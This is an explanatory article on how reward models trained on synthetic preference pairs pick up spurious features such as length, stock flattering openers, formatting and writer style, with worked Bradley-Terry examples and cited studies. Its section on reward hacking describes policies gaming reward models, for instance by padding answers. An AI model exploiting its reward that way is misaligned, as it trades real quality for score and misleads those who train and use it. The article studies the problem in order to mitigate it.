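# Spurious features and lack of variety in synthetic preference data for reward models

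## What is synthetic preference data, and what does a reward model learn from it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use it in place of human judgement when they train language models, because training requires many more judgements than people could supply. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). In early versions of this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people labelled the pairs, but models now do much of the labelling. A synthetic pair is a preference pair in which a model produced the responses, the label or the embeddings (the vectors of numbers that a language model uses to represent text internally).

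### One pair, from prompt to trained model

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) gives an example from customer service. A customer writes that an order is several days late and asks for an update. Response A apologises, sympathises and promises that staff are sorting the matter out. Response B tells the customer that these things happen and that there is no need to stress. A language model reads both, along with a short description of good service (courteous, clear, concise, direct), and picks A. The request, the two responses and the model's choice make up one preference pair.

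The reward model that learns from this pair is usually a language model with a small addition. It processes the prompt and one response as a single text. A linear layer then turns the network's internal vector at the last position into a score. Before training the scores mean nothing. They acquire a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons that converts two scores into a probability:

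P(A is better than B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that this rule gives to the label:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, σ(1.0) is about 0.731, and the loss is −log(0.731), or about 0.313 with natural logarithms. Other scores for the same pair would give other losses:

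| Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Probability given to the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.0, the order is already right, but a wider gap would still lower the loss, so the update pushes the scores further apart. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gives to the preferred response, which is 0.269 here and would be 0.731 if the scores were reversed. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so 102 and 101 would produce the same loss, and a score on its own has no absolute meaning.

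The loss also contains no information about why A is better. Response A is more courteous than B, longer (24 words to 16), and opens with an apology. Neither response includes the order's location. The label fits all three properties equally well, so a reward model could lower its loss on this pair by scoring any of them more highly. The network can learn which one to use only from other pairs, where the three properties don't all occur in the same response.

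Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to improve another language model, the policy. The policy is the model that they train or steer with the scores. Steering can be as simple as best-of-N: the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the highest. This leaves the policy's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes them. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. In a common form the policy maximises the average of

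r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

where y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to it, π₀ is the policy as it stood before this training, and β sets the price of drifting away from that starting point. In both uses the reward model scores responses one at a time, although it learned from pairs. A policy trained on many pairs like the one above would surely apologise for a late parcel. Whether it would also look up the parcel depends on what the reward model took from the rest of its data.

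Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes rewards based on checkable answers and on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each response. Bradley-Terry reward models remain the usual choice for preferences that cannot be checked mechanically.

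### Why developers make pairs synthetically

The most obvious reason to use synthetic preference data is that it costs less. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared how much data of each kind a fixed budget buys. They put the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic pair at $0.0102 for general helpfulness or $0.0194 for summarisation. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Almost all of the synthetic cost came from labelling. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while judging them cost $1,053 because the judge model voted 32 times on every pair.

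The human figure is a rough estimate. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from an earlier project's crowdworker costs, and it covers only labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large data-curation project for reward models, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair. At those prices, the gap shrinks from about 130-fold to roughly 10- to 70-fold, which is still large.

The size of a preference dataset depends on annotation time as well as cost. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent about nine months on the Skywork annotation. Fewer than 500,000 pairs received full human verification, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Curation mattered more than volume, however. In an earlier mixture of 16 million pairs, a carefully curated 1.8% (290,000 pairs) was enough to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion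 parameters.

A third motive for using synthetic data is to cover rare topics. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that the noise from differences in annotators' expertise may be significant in knowledge-intensive tasks. A developer who wants pairs about an obscure branch of tax law may find few users who ask about it and few annotators who can judge the answers. A model will produce such pairs on request, but it may not judge them well.

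The responses, the label or the embeddings of a preference pair can be synthetic. A language model can write the responses, for instance by deliberately making a good answer worse, as in *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). An AI judge, which is a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, can supply the label. Lambert traces the earliest documented large-scale use of AI judges for this to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which the judge applies written principles. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) uses latent-space synthesis, which makes new pairs by altering embeddings instead of writing text.

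### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property that makes a response better, such as correctness or relevance. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not make the response better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this distinction and calls core features "causal attributes". The paper assumes that true quality depends only on the prompt and the core features, so once those are fixed, the spurious features give no further information about quality. It also assumes that if a different writer and a different labeller repeated the whole process, the link from core features to quality would hold, while the correlations with spurious features might change.

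Length is the standard example of a spurious feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain answer names heart health, stronger muscles and less stress in ten words. The padded answer makes much the same points in 41 words of heavier language. It also adds jogging, cycling and thirty minutes a day, so even an illustration of pure padding changes the content a little.

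A stock opening phrase is a cleaner case, because congratulating the user on an insightful question doesn't make an answer more accurate. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test that adds the same flattering prefix to the chosen response with probability 0.8 and to the rejected response with probability 0.2. If the two draws are independent, 68% of the pairs have the prefix on only one response, and a reward model that always scored the prefixed response higher would rank 94% of those pairs correctly.

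Whether a feature is spurious depends on the prompt. A numbered list suits a how-to guide, where the reader has to carry out steps in order, and *How2Everything* (2026), a project on such guides, gives its models a separate reward for the required step format. The same list can spoil an answer that has to build an argument. Training data don't clearly separate these cases. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of this preference reflects real taste. On pairs that differed mainly in structure, reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five features in the study. The preference becomes an error when a reward model applies it to prompts where prose would serve better.

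Length can also be relevant to quality, since some users ask for detail and a thorough answer often needs room, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. So a reward model should not ignore length altogether. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ask only that length make no difference to the score when correctness stays the same. Using school mathematics problems, they compared wrong answers with correct ones, some of ordinary length (171 words on average) and some padded to 477. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained on data curated against verbosity, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one, so a penalty on length can be as spurious as a bonus.

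### Reward hacking and the two worries about synthetic pairs

Mistakes of this kind matter because the policy can learn to exploit them, raising its score while true quality stalls or falls. This is called reward hacking. Xiao and Zhu compare it to a student who earns points for finished homework and copies the solutions from the internet, though the policy needs no intent to cheat because training reinforces whatever scores well. *How2Everything* reports a measured example that used an automatic pass-or-fail scorer instead of a Bradley-Terry model. When the reward included a term for length, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote guides averaging 97 tokens (word fragments), about the length of the human references. Without the term, the average rose to 149 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 48.6 to 67.0. The project treats the gain as verbosity hacking, although the score can't be used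 to rule out that some of the extra words helped readers.

One worry about synthetic pairs is that they carry a spurious signal: the model that wrote or judged the responses may introduce a feature that correlates with being chosen, and the reward model learns that feature. Human data can have the same problem. Banerjee and colleagues tested a dataset whose preferences are inferred from Reddit scores, which reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. In every model family, the models they trained on it performed worse than they had before that training. The spurious signal is probably more regular in synthetic pairs, because the quirks of many annotators partly cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat its own across a hundred thousand pairs. Lambert likewise warns that AI feedback is easier to start with but can have unintended, systematic effects throughout the data.

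The other worry is that the pairs are too alike, so each new one adds little. In the budget comparison, synthetic data brought most of its improvement in the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. One model's helpfulness win rate against reference answers fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the synthetic budget reached $1,000. The better human helpfulness data kept improving results up to $13,000, where it overtook the synthetic data for two of three models. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the synthetic gains levelled off because one small generator wrote every example and one judge labelled it, so further examples added less and less that was new. They had already seeded each conversation with a random persona to add variety.

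This evidence is indirect. The study used DPO without training a separate reward model, and it did not test the explanation by trying a second generator or judge. On summarisation, the human data did not catch up at any budget, so variety cannot be the only thing that matters. Using a single generator and a single judge also makes spurious correlations harder to rule out. Under the stability assumption of Srivastava and colleagues, a spurious correlation may change when someone else writes or labels the responses, but a dataset with one writer and one labeller cannot show such a change.

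## Why would a reward model learn a feature that has nothing to do with quality?

Anything that differs between the chosen and the rejected response can help to lower the Bradley-Terry loss. To see how, suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features of the response:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here φ₁ might measure correctness, while φ₂ might be 1 if the response opens with a stock phrase and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's leaves a weighted sum of differences, dₖ = φₖ(x, chosen) − φₖ(x, rejected). The probability that the model gives to the label is then

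σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the feature differences as inputs. It has no constant term, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability of p into 1 − p. The connection is much older than language models. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall modelled a competitor's ability as a linear combination of features in 1973, and Böckenholt recast the Bradley-Terry model as a special logistic regression in 1988.

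The last layer of a reward model computes such a weighted sum, using the entries of the network's internal vector as features. If a developer trained only that layer, this description would be exact. But training usually changes the earlier layers too, so the features change along with their weights.

Each training pair changes the weight wₖ in proportion to (1 − p)dₖ, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the label. A feature equally present in both responses has dₖ = 0, so its weight does not change. Every other feature's weight changes by the same formula, whether the feature is a stock phrase or correctness.

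### A marker in 200 pairs

Take 100 natural pairs in which the reward model can see no difference in quality between the responses. One response in each pair carries a marker, such as the stock phrase, and the marked response wins 50 times. With w as the weight on the marker, the total loss is

−50 log σ(w) − 50 log σ(−w)

The loss is lowest when σ(w) equals the marked response's actual win rate of 0.5, so the model learns w = 0, which is correct because the marker does not predict which response wins.

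We now add 100 synthetic pairs in which the chosen response always carries the marker and the rejected one never does. The model again detects no difference in quality. The marked response has won 150 of the 200 comparisons in total, so the best fit is σ(w) = 0.75, which gives w = log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10.

| Training pairs | Wins for the marked response | Fitted weight on the marker |
|---|---|---|
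| 100 natural | 50 of 100 | 0 |
| 100 natural and 100 synthetic | 150 of 200 | 1.10 |
| 100 synthetic | 100 of 100 | No finite value |

With the synthetic pairs alone, the loss is −100 log σ(w), which keeps falling as w rises, so no finite weight minimises it. Logistic regression can lack a finite best fit when some combination of inputs predicts every outcome, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* examines this problem for paired comparisons. In practice, the weight stops growing because the updates shrink as p approaches 1 and because developers limit the training time or penalise large weights. The final weight depends on those settings and does not measure the marker's value.

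A weight of 1.10 is large enough to change rankings. Suppose a reward model would prefer response A to response B with probability 0.70 on quality alone. Putting the marker on B cuts that probability to about 0.44, so B ranks first. The model also does worse on the natural pairs it started from. It gives the marked response in each pair a 75% chance of being preferred, although the true rate is 50%, and its average loss on these pairs rises from 0.693 to 0.837.

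### Mean bias and leakage

The example has one feature and no visible quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out what happens with many core and spurious features at once. They analyse DPO with a log-linear policy: the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of features and θ is the list of weights. For such a policy the DPO loss on a pair is

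−log σ(β θ̃ · Δφ)

where θ̃ is how far the weights have moved from their starting values and Δφ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. This is the same logistic regression as before, apart from the scale β. The results therefore apply equally to a reward model with a linear score, by setting β to 1 and starting the weights at zero.

The analysis also assumes that changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences, and that no feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others. Finally, it assumes that the score gaps are small enough for a straight line to approximate the logistic function: σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. The error is below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2.

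With unlimited data, the weights then settle where

Σθ̃ = (2/β)μ

Here μ is the average of Δφ over all training pairs, and Σ is the matrix of average products of the differences. For one core feature (c) and one spurious feature (s), solving the two equations gives the spurious weight as

θ̃ₛ = (2/β) · (Σcc μₛ − Σsc μc) / (Σcc Σss − Σsc²)

The first term in the numerator is the mean spurious bias. If the marker appears more often in winners than in losers, μₛ is not zero, and the model tends to give the marker weight. In the 200-pair example, μₛ is (150 − 50)/200 = 0.5, Σss is 1 and the core differences are zero. With β = 1, the formula reduces to 2μₛ/Σss and gives a weight of 1.0, close to the exact 1.10. For the synthetic pairs alone, it gives 2, while the exact weight is unbounded. The approximation works best when features predict the label only weakly.

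Moya and colleagues call the second term leakage. It arises when differences in the marker correlate with differences in core features, and it can give the marker weight even if chosen and rejected responses carry it equally often. Suppose the chosen response is always more correct. In half the pairs, it is more correct by three units and carries the marker. In the other half, it is more correct by one unit, and the rejected response carries the marker. The marker's average difference is zero, yet the equations put a weight of 1 on correctness and −1 on the marker.

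This happens because the approximate equations are those of a least-squares fit in which every pair has the same target score gap, 2/β. Scoring on correctness alone would make the gap three times as large in some pairs as in others. Penalising the marker makes the gaps equal, because it lowers the gap in one half of the pairs (3 − 1 = 2) and raises it in the other (1 + 1 = 2). Leakage can therefore produce a penalty on a harmless feature, even one that accompanies the larger advantages in quality.

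Moya and colleagues prove that if either the mean spurious bias or the correlation is nonzero, the spurious weight is also nonzero, except when the two terms cancel exactly. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) stress in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that this holds even if the label never favours the worse response, as in the leakage example above.

### Why more pairs do not remove the weight

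Both μ and Σ are averages over the distribution that the pairs come from, so a larger sample makes their estimates more precise but doesn't change their true values. If the marked response wins 15,000 of 20,000 comparisons instead of 150 of 200, the model still fits the same wrong weight of 1.10, and the standard error falls from about 0.16 to 0.016.

Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall at deployment into two terms. The estimation term comes from having a finite sample and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term comes from the difference between the best weights for the training distribution and those for the deployment distribution. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't change the shift term, so the developer has to collect a different kind, for example by adding ties.

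The shift term also shows that a spurious weight does little harm while the marker predicts quality as it did in training, but does harm when that association weakens or reverses. Reward models are especially exposed to such changes because selecting or training a policy with them makes high-scoring features more common. Once every response opens with the stock phrase, the phrase no longer helps predict which responses are better.

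In one experiment, Moya and colleagues mixed the core and spurious features through a random nonlinear function, so that a small neural network didn't receive either one directly. After training the network, they tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy was about 25%, half what guessing would achieve, and Thornley and colleagues report that it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The log-linear theory doesn't strictly cover such a network, so this is evidence that the problem persists without the theory's simplifications.

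Moya and colleagues found a milder version of this in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to choose between hotels when irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with the hotels' true value. Its accuracy was 92% on pairs with the same correlation, 74% when they removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. The model had evidently learned something about price and location too, since it still beat chance. However, the training correlation was 0.99, much stronger than one would expect for most stylistic features in ordinary preference data.

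### The case in which the marker earns nothing

A standard result in statistics seems to contradict all this. If the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model of the core features, and the reward model observes all of those features, then maximum likelihood (choosing the weights that make the labels most probable) gives the marker no weight in the limit of unlimited data, even if the marker correlates strongly with quality.

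Suppose that one response in each pair is more correct by one unit and that the true weight on correctness is 1. The more correct response then wins 73.1% of the time. Suppose also that the marker appears in the more correct response in 80% of pairs and in the less correct response in the other 20%. The marked response wins about 64% of all comparisons, so the marker predicts the label. But the more correct response wins 73.1% of the time whether or not it has the marker, so the marker adds no information once the model accounts for correctness, and its best weight is zero.

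In the theory of Moya and colleagues, this is a case of exact cancellation. The mean spurious bias and the correlation are both nonzero, but μₛ equals (Σsc/Σcc)μc, so the numerator of the formula is zero. The theorem allows such exceptions, which are vanishingly rare among all possible values of μ and Σ. They may not be rare in practice, because the process that produces the labels also determines μ and Σ, and the most familiar model of that process makes the terms cancel. A correlation between a marker and quality is therefore not enough to show that a reward model will rely on the marker, since something must also depart from this textbook case.

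The most important departure is probably that the reward model cannot detect every difference in quality. With the same data, a model might be unable to tell which response is more correct, perhaps because the question concerns an obscure point of tax law. The marker is then the only usable evidence, and its weight becomes log(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57. A model that could judge correctness imperfectly would give the marker a weight between this value and the earlier one. The labels are the same in both cases, so whether the marker gets weight depends on the reward model's abilities as well as on the data.

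A later version of the hotel task, in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), has this structure. A hotel's true value depends on its price, distance and star rating, plus a fixed random term for each hotel. The irrelevant fields correlate with this total, so they can carry information about the random term that the price, distance and rating do not. Using these fields can therefore help a model predict the labels.

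The labels may also depend on more than the core features. In the 200-pair example, the process that made the synthetic pairs always put the marker in the chosen response, regardless of quality. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* raised a related case, in which the labels record how good a response looks at a quick glance. If that impression determines the label, it is the best possible predictor of the label, and the model will put nearly all its weight on it. The model would then be fitting its data correctly, and the fault would be in the labels.

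Synthetic labels can also be too consistent. Suppose that in each of the 100 synthetic pairs, the chosen response carries the marker and is also one unit more correct, and that noisier pairs elsewhere in the data hold the weight on correctness at 1. That weight predicts a win rate of 73.1%, but the win rate in the synthetic pairs is 100%, and the marker makes up part of the difference. If the data still includes the 100 natural pairs from before, the marker's best weight is about 0.66. It would fall to 0.35 if the weight on correctness were 2, and to 0.07 if it were 4. Visible quality therefore protects against the marker only to the extent that the model can put weight on it. Mixing noisy human labels with synthetic labels that never vary could leave this kind of gap between the win rate that quality predicts and the one in the synthetic data.

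Training may also stop before the weights reach their final values. At the start, every score gap is zero, p is 0.5 for every pair, and the first update moves each weight in proportion to its average difference alone. In the textbook example above, this update moves the marker's weight 60% as far as the weight on correctness. Further training would bring the marker's weight back to zero, but some of it remains if the developer stops early or penalises large weights.

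How much faster a model learns the marker than the core signal depends on the marker's strength and on how lopsided the data are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses this for ordinary classifiers, in an idealised network with separate parts for the core and the spurious signal. The spurious part learns faster when its signal strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the core signal, where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.75, the marker must be more than twice as strong as the core signal to be learned faster, but at α = 0.95 it only has to be about 11% stronger. When the spurious part learns faster, the loss on examples that break the pattern rises at the start of training, even as the loss on the majority falls. A surface marker is plausibly a far stronger signal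 to a language model than correctness is, though the paper doesn't measure this for reward models.

### Shortcuts as changes to a text

The log-linear theory describes how much weight each feature in a fixed list gets, but real shortcuts rarely correspond to separate entries in such a list. An answer can be padded by repeating a point, adding caveats or explaining the obvious, and each of these changes the network's internal vector in a different way. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe a shortcut as a change made to a response, such as lengthening it or making its tone more agreeable. A sound reward model should give the same score before and after any such change that doesn't affect quality.

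In one account, a reward model can rely on something that corresponds to no single feature. The network maps each response to two sets of internal features, one spurious and one that carries the desired traits. Both can be complicated functions of the text. The model can lower its loss just by separating the chosen and rejected responses along the spurious set. Its accuracy will look fine on similar data, where the same separation works, but will drop on data where the spurious features no longer go with the chosen response.

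A reward model can also learn several shortcuts at once. A chosen response may be longer, warmer and more flattering than the rejected one, and a model that stops rewarding length can still separate the two by tone. Ye and colleagues found signs of this in a standard Bradley-Terry reward model built on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Its scores correlated strongly with response length and, to a lesser degree, with tone and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). These correlations don't prove that the model relied on those features, since longer answers may also have been better.

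The proposed correction, PRISM, changes the loss in two ways. It requires a wider score gap between paired responses that match on the listed shortcuts, so the model has to use some other difference to separate them. It also penalises correlation between scores and shortcut features within a batch of training examples. The correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell to nearly zero. However, the corrected model still ranked only 46.9% of pairs correctly on the hardest tier of RM-Bench, a benchmark that combines subtle changes in content with changes in style, so other obstacles to judging quality evidently remained.

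Treating shortcuts as harmless changes is an idealisation. The mathematics assumes that the changes form a group, so every change must have an exact inverse, but there is no general way to shorten a padded answer back to the original text. It also leaves open which changes are harmless. The features that Ye and colleagues extract include length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, but also creativity and helpfulness, and a reward model whose scores didn't depend on helpfulness would miss much of what it is meant to measure.

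## How do spurious features enter when a model writes the responses?

When a model writes the responses, a developer can often label a pair without anyone reading it. The developer can ask for a good answer and a bad one, take the better answer from a stronger model, or damage one answer on purpose. This saves the work of judging, but the label now depends on how each response was produced. That breaks the condition under which a marker gets no weight, which is that the label depends only on the core features. Anything in the text that reveals a response's origin now predicts the label.

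### Contrasting prompts

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) prompts one model twice, once for a response with a desired quality, such as being considerate, and once for a response with the opposite quality. The first response becomes the chosen one and the second the rejected one.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night. Under the considerate prompt, the model writes, "That sounds exhausting. Try talking to your neighbour first, because they may not know that the dog barks while they are out." Under the inconsiderate prompt, it writes, "Who cares? Bang on the wall until somebody shuts it up." The first response is kinder and gives better advice. It is also twice as long, opens with sympathy and contains no rhetorical question.

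A model told to write a rude response exaggerates the rudeness, so a reward model can rank the pair correctly just by detecting the exaggeration. Detecting exaggeration doesn't help much when both answers are polite but one recommends something illegal. The chosen responses may also be easy to identify if the model opens every considerate answer with the same sympathetic phrase. However, because one model writes both responses, its general habits of vocabulary and layout appear in both and largely cancel out.

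A milder negative prompt would make the two responses more similar. But the model would probably follow it less often, and some of the rejected responses would then be as good as the chosen ones.

### A strong model against a weak one

A developer can also take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. Suppose the question is why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The strong model writes: "Good question! Cold speeds up **retrogradation**, in which the starch forms crystals again." The weak model writes: "The cold air in the fridge dries the bread out." The strong model's explanation is better, but its response also has a greeting, bold type and jargon. If it usually writes this way, the reward model can use that style as a shortcut for telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

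The strong model's style can predict the label better than correctness does. Suppose the strong model gives the more correct answer in 80 of 100 pairs and the weak model does so in the other 20, but the label favours the strong model in all 100. If each difference counts as one unit, the average difference is 1.0 for style and 0.6 for correctness, so the first training update moves the weight on style about 1.7 times as far as the weight on correctness. In the 20 pairs where the weak model's answer is more correct, the label is wrong and only style predicts it. Because style alone predicts every label, increasing its weight always lowers the training loss, so no finite weight is best.

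There is good evidence that reward models respond to who wrote a text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two datasets of human preferences. In one of them, PRISM, 21 different models answer the users' opening messages. In the other, Community Alignment, a single model writes every response. For each dataset they trained 25 small reward models on overlapping subsets, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They could then measure how much a pair depends on having been seen:

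memorisation = average P(chosen preferred), pair in training − average P(chosen preferred), pair held out

P is the probability from the Bradley-Terry model. If a pair gets 0.9 when it is in the training data and 0.4 when it is not, its memorisation score is 0.5, and the reward models rank it correctly only because they were trained on it.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small network to predict these scores from features of the pair, and estimated how much each group of features contributed to the predictions. In PRISM, the identity of the writing model contributed most, with an average of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the gap between the user's two ratings and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models never received the names of the writing models, so they must have picked up the differences from the text.

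The reward models learned a ranking of the 21 writers that closely matched the human one. When a usually preferred writer lost, they did badly on held-out pairs but much better on pairs they had trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models associate a writer's idiosyncrasies with preference and memorise the exceptions.

Recognising which model wrote an answer gives a reward model some information about average quality, because some models write better answers than others. It misleads the reward model when the better writer gives the worse answer, which is when a reward model is most needed. The results are associations and do not establish what the reward models compute internally. Most of the reward models had one billion parameters, although a check with three billion gave similar results. Training ran for three epochs (passes through the data), although accuracy on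 held-out data peaked after one, and the extra training probably made memorisation more visible.

None of these reward models trained on AI-labelled pairs, so the conclusion here about strong-against-weak data is an inference. In PRISM, even the best writer's responses are sometimes rejected, and each rejection raises the training loss of a reward model that relies on that writer's style. In strong-against-weak data, the strong writer's response is always preferred, so nothing in the labels discourages this shortcut. A reward model probably relies on it more heavily there than in PRISM, though how much more is unknown.

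Taking both responses from the same model prevents reward models from relying on the writer's identity, but other spurious features may remain. Community Alignment pairs responses this way, yet reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education, and memorised these users' training pairs instead. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models had apparently fitted some trace of how the dataset was collected.

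The study also found that, in both datasets, the size of the human preference strongly predicted how well the reward models did on pairs they had trained on, but was a much weaker predictor for held-out pairs. The models seem to have used their capacity on easy pairs, where widening the score gap safely lowers the loss. Synthetic pairs built to have an obvious winner are probably easy in the same sense. If so, they would take up training effort that subtle pairs need more.

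### Edited responses

Editing seems to be the cleanest of these constructions. In editing methods such as RMBoost, a model changes part of an existing response, so the two responses in each pair share most of their text, and features of that shared text can't distinguish them.

Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The original answer is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The damaged version is "Boil it for three minutes on a gas stove, then cool it in cold water." The reward model is meant to learn from the change in boiling time, but the editing model has also added an irrelevant detail, the gas stove. Because the two answers are otherwise identical, any trace of editing is easy to detect. If the editing model tends to add such details whenever it plants an error, the reward model can learn to penalise them without learning the correct boiling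 time.

When the questions are about images, researchers can check directly for spurious features by removing the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets of such questions. In one of them, POVID, a model creates the rejected response by inserting false details into a standard answer. A reward model trained on POVID ranked 100.0% of POVID's test pairs correctly, but its accuracy on pairs from another dataset fell as low as 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

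A second reward model, trained and tested on the same pairs without the images, reached 99.5% accuracy. Without the images, the model could not check whether a description was true, so it must have used something in the text. Length explains little of this. The chosen response was longer in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so always picking the shorter response would rank at most about 68% of pairs correctly, and balancing the lengths in the test set lowered the text-only model's accuracy only slightly.

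Li and colleagues suggest that descriptive details irrelevant to the question reveal which response was rejected, as in the egg example. They found such details in a rejected POVID response. When they slightly reworded both responses, neither the reward model with the image nor the one without it scored the correct response higher. This explanation rests on a worked example, so it is less certain than the accuracy figures.

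Text-only shortcuts can also arise without editing. On the other two datasets, too, removing the images from training and testing lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. What models learned from POVID transferred especially badly, but the three datasets differ in many respects besides editing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure was due to editing. Li and colleagues found stronger evidence that shortcuts were at fault: when they gave more weight to pairs that the text-only model got wrong, average accuracy across datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

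A developer can also avoid planting errors, for example by collecting questions with known answers, sampling several responses to each and having a model check them against the known answer. The preferred and rejected responses are then both ordinary attempts at the question, and the errors are ones that a model makes without prompting. The ranking rule can still introduce a spurious feature. Suppose it ranks right answers in the required format first, wrong answers in that format second and wrong answers without it last. A response in the format then never ranks below one without it, which is a spurious signal unless the prompt asks for the format.

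### How few pairs it takes

A spurious feature can bias a reward model even if it doesn't appear throughout the dataset. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how many biased pairs it takes to make a reward model favor lists or bold type. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. They kept pairs with clearly different scores, then removed those containing the formats under study.

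To make the biased pairs, they collected formatted responses from seven open models and removed the formatting from a copy of each, leaving the content the same. They labeled the formatted version as chosen and the plain copy as rejected. They then mixed a small number of these pairs into the filtered data and trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs per format that differed only in that format. A model with no preference would pick the formatted version 50% of the time.

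| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

Except in the first and last rows, the figures for bold and for lists come from separate reward models. The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. With 200 test pairs, a difference of a few points, such as the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% for bold, could be chance. The rise from 51.0% to 71.5% for lists is much too large to be chance.

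The filtering probably explains much of this sensitivity. After the deletions, the added pairs made up less than 1% of the dataset, but they were the only evidence about lists, and every pair favoured the list. The two texts in each pair also had the same content, so correctness could not explain the label.

In ordinary data, lists appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so the same 500 pairs would probably have less effect. But a synthetic generator's quirks may be closer to the filtered case. If a stock phrase appears only in the synthetic pairs, and always in the chosen response, the rest of the data contains no counterexamples.

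There is only weak evidence that deleting formatted pairs leaves some of the bias in place. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the 57.5% preference for bold in the first row, but a reward model with no preference would score that far from 50% in about one in thirty tests of this size. Another reward model they trained after deleting the formatted pairs scored 49.0%. The drawbacks of deletion are clearer. It removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on the hard conversations in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

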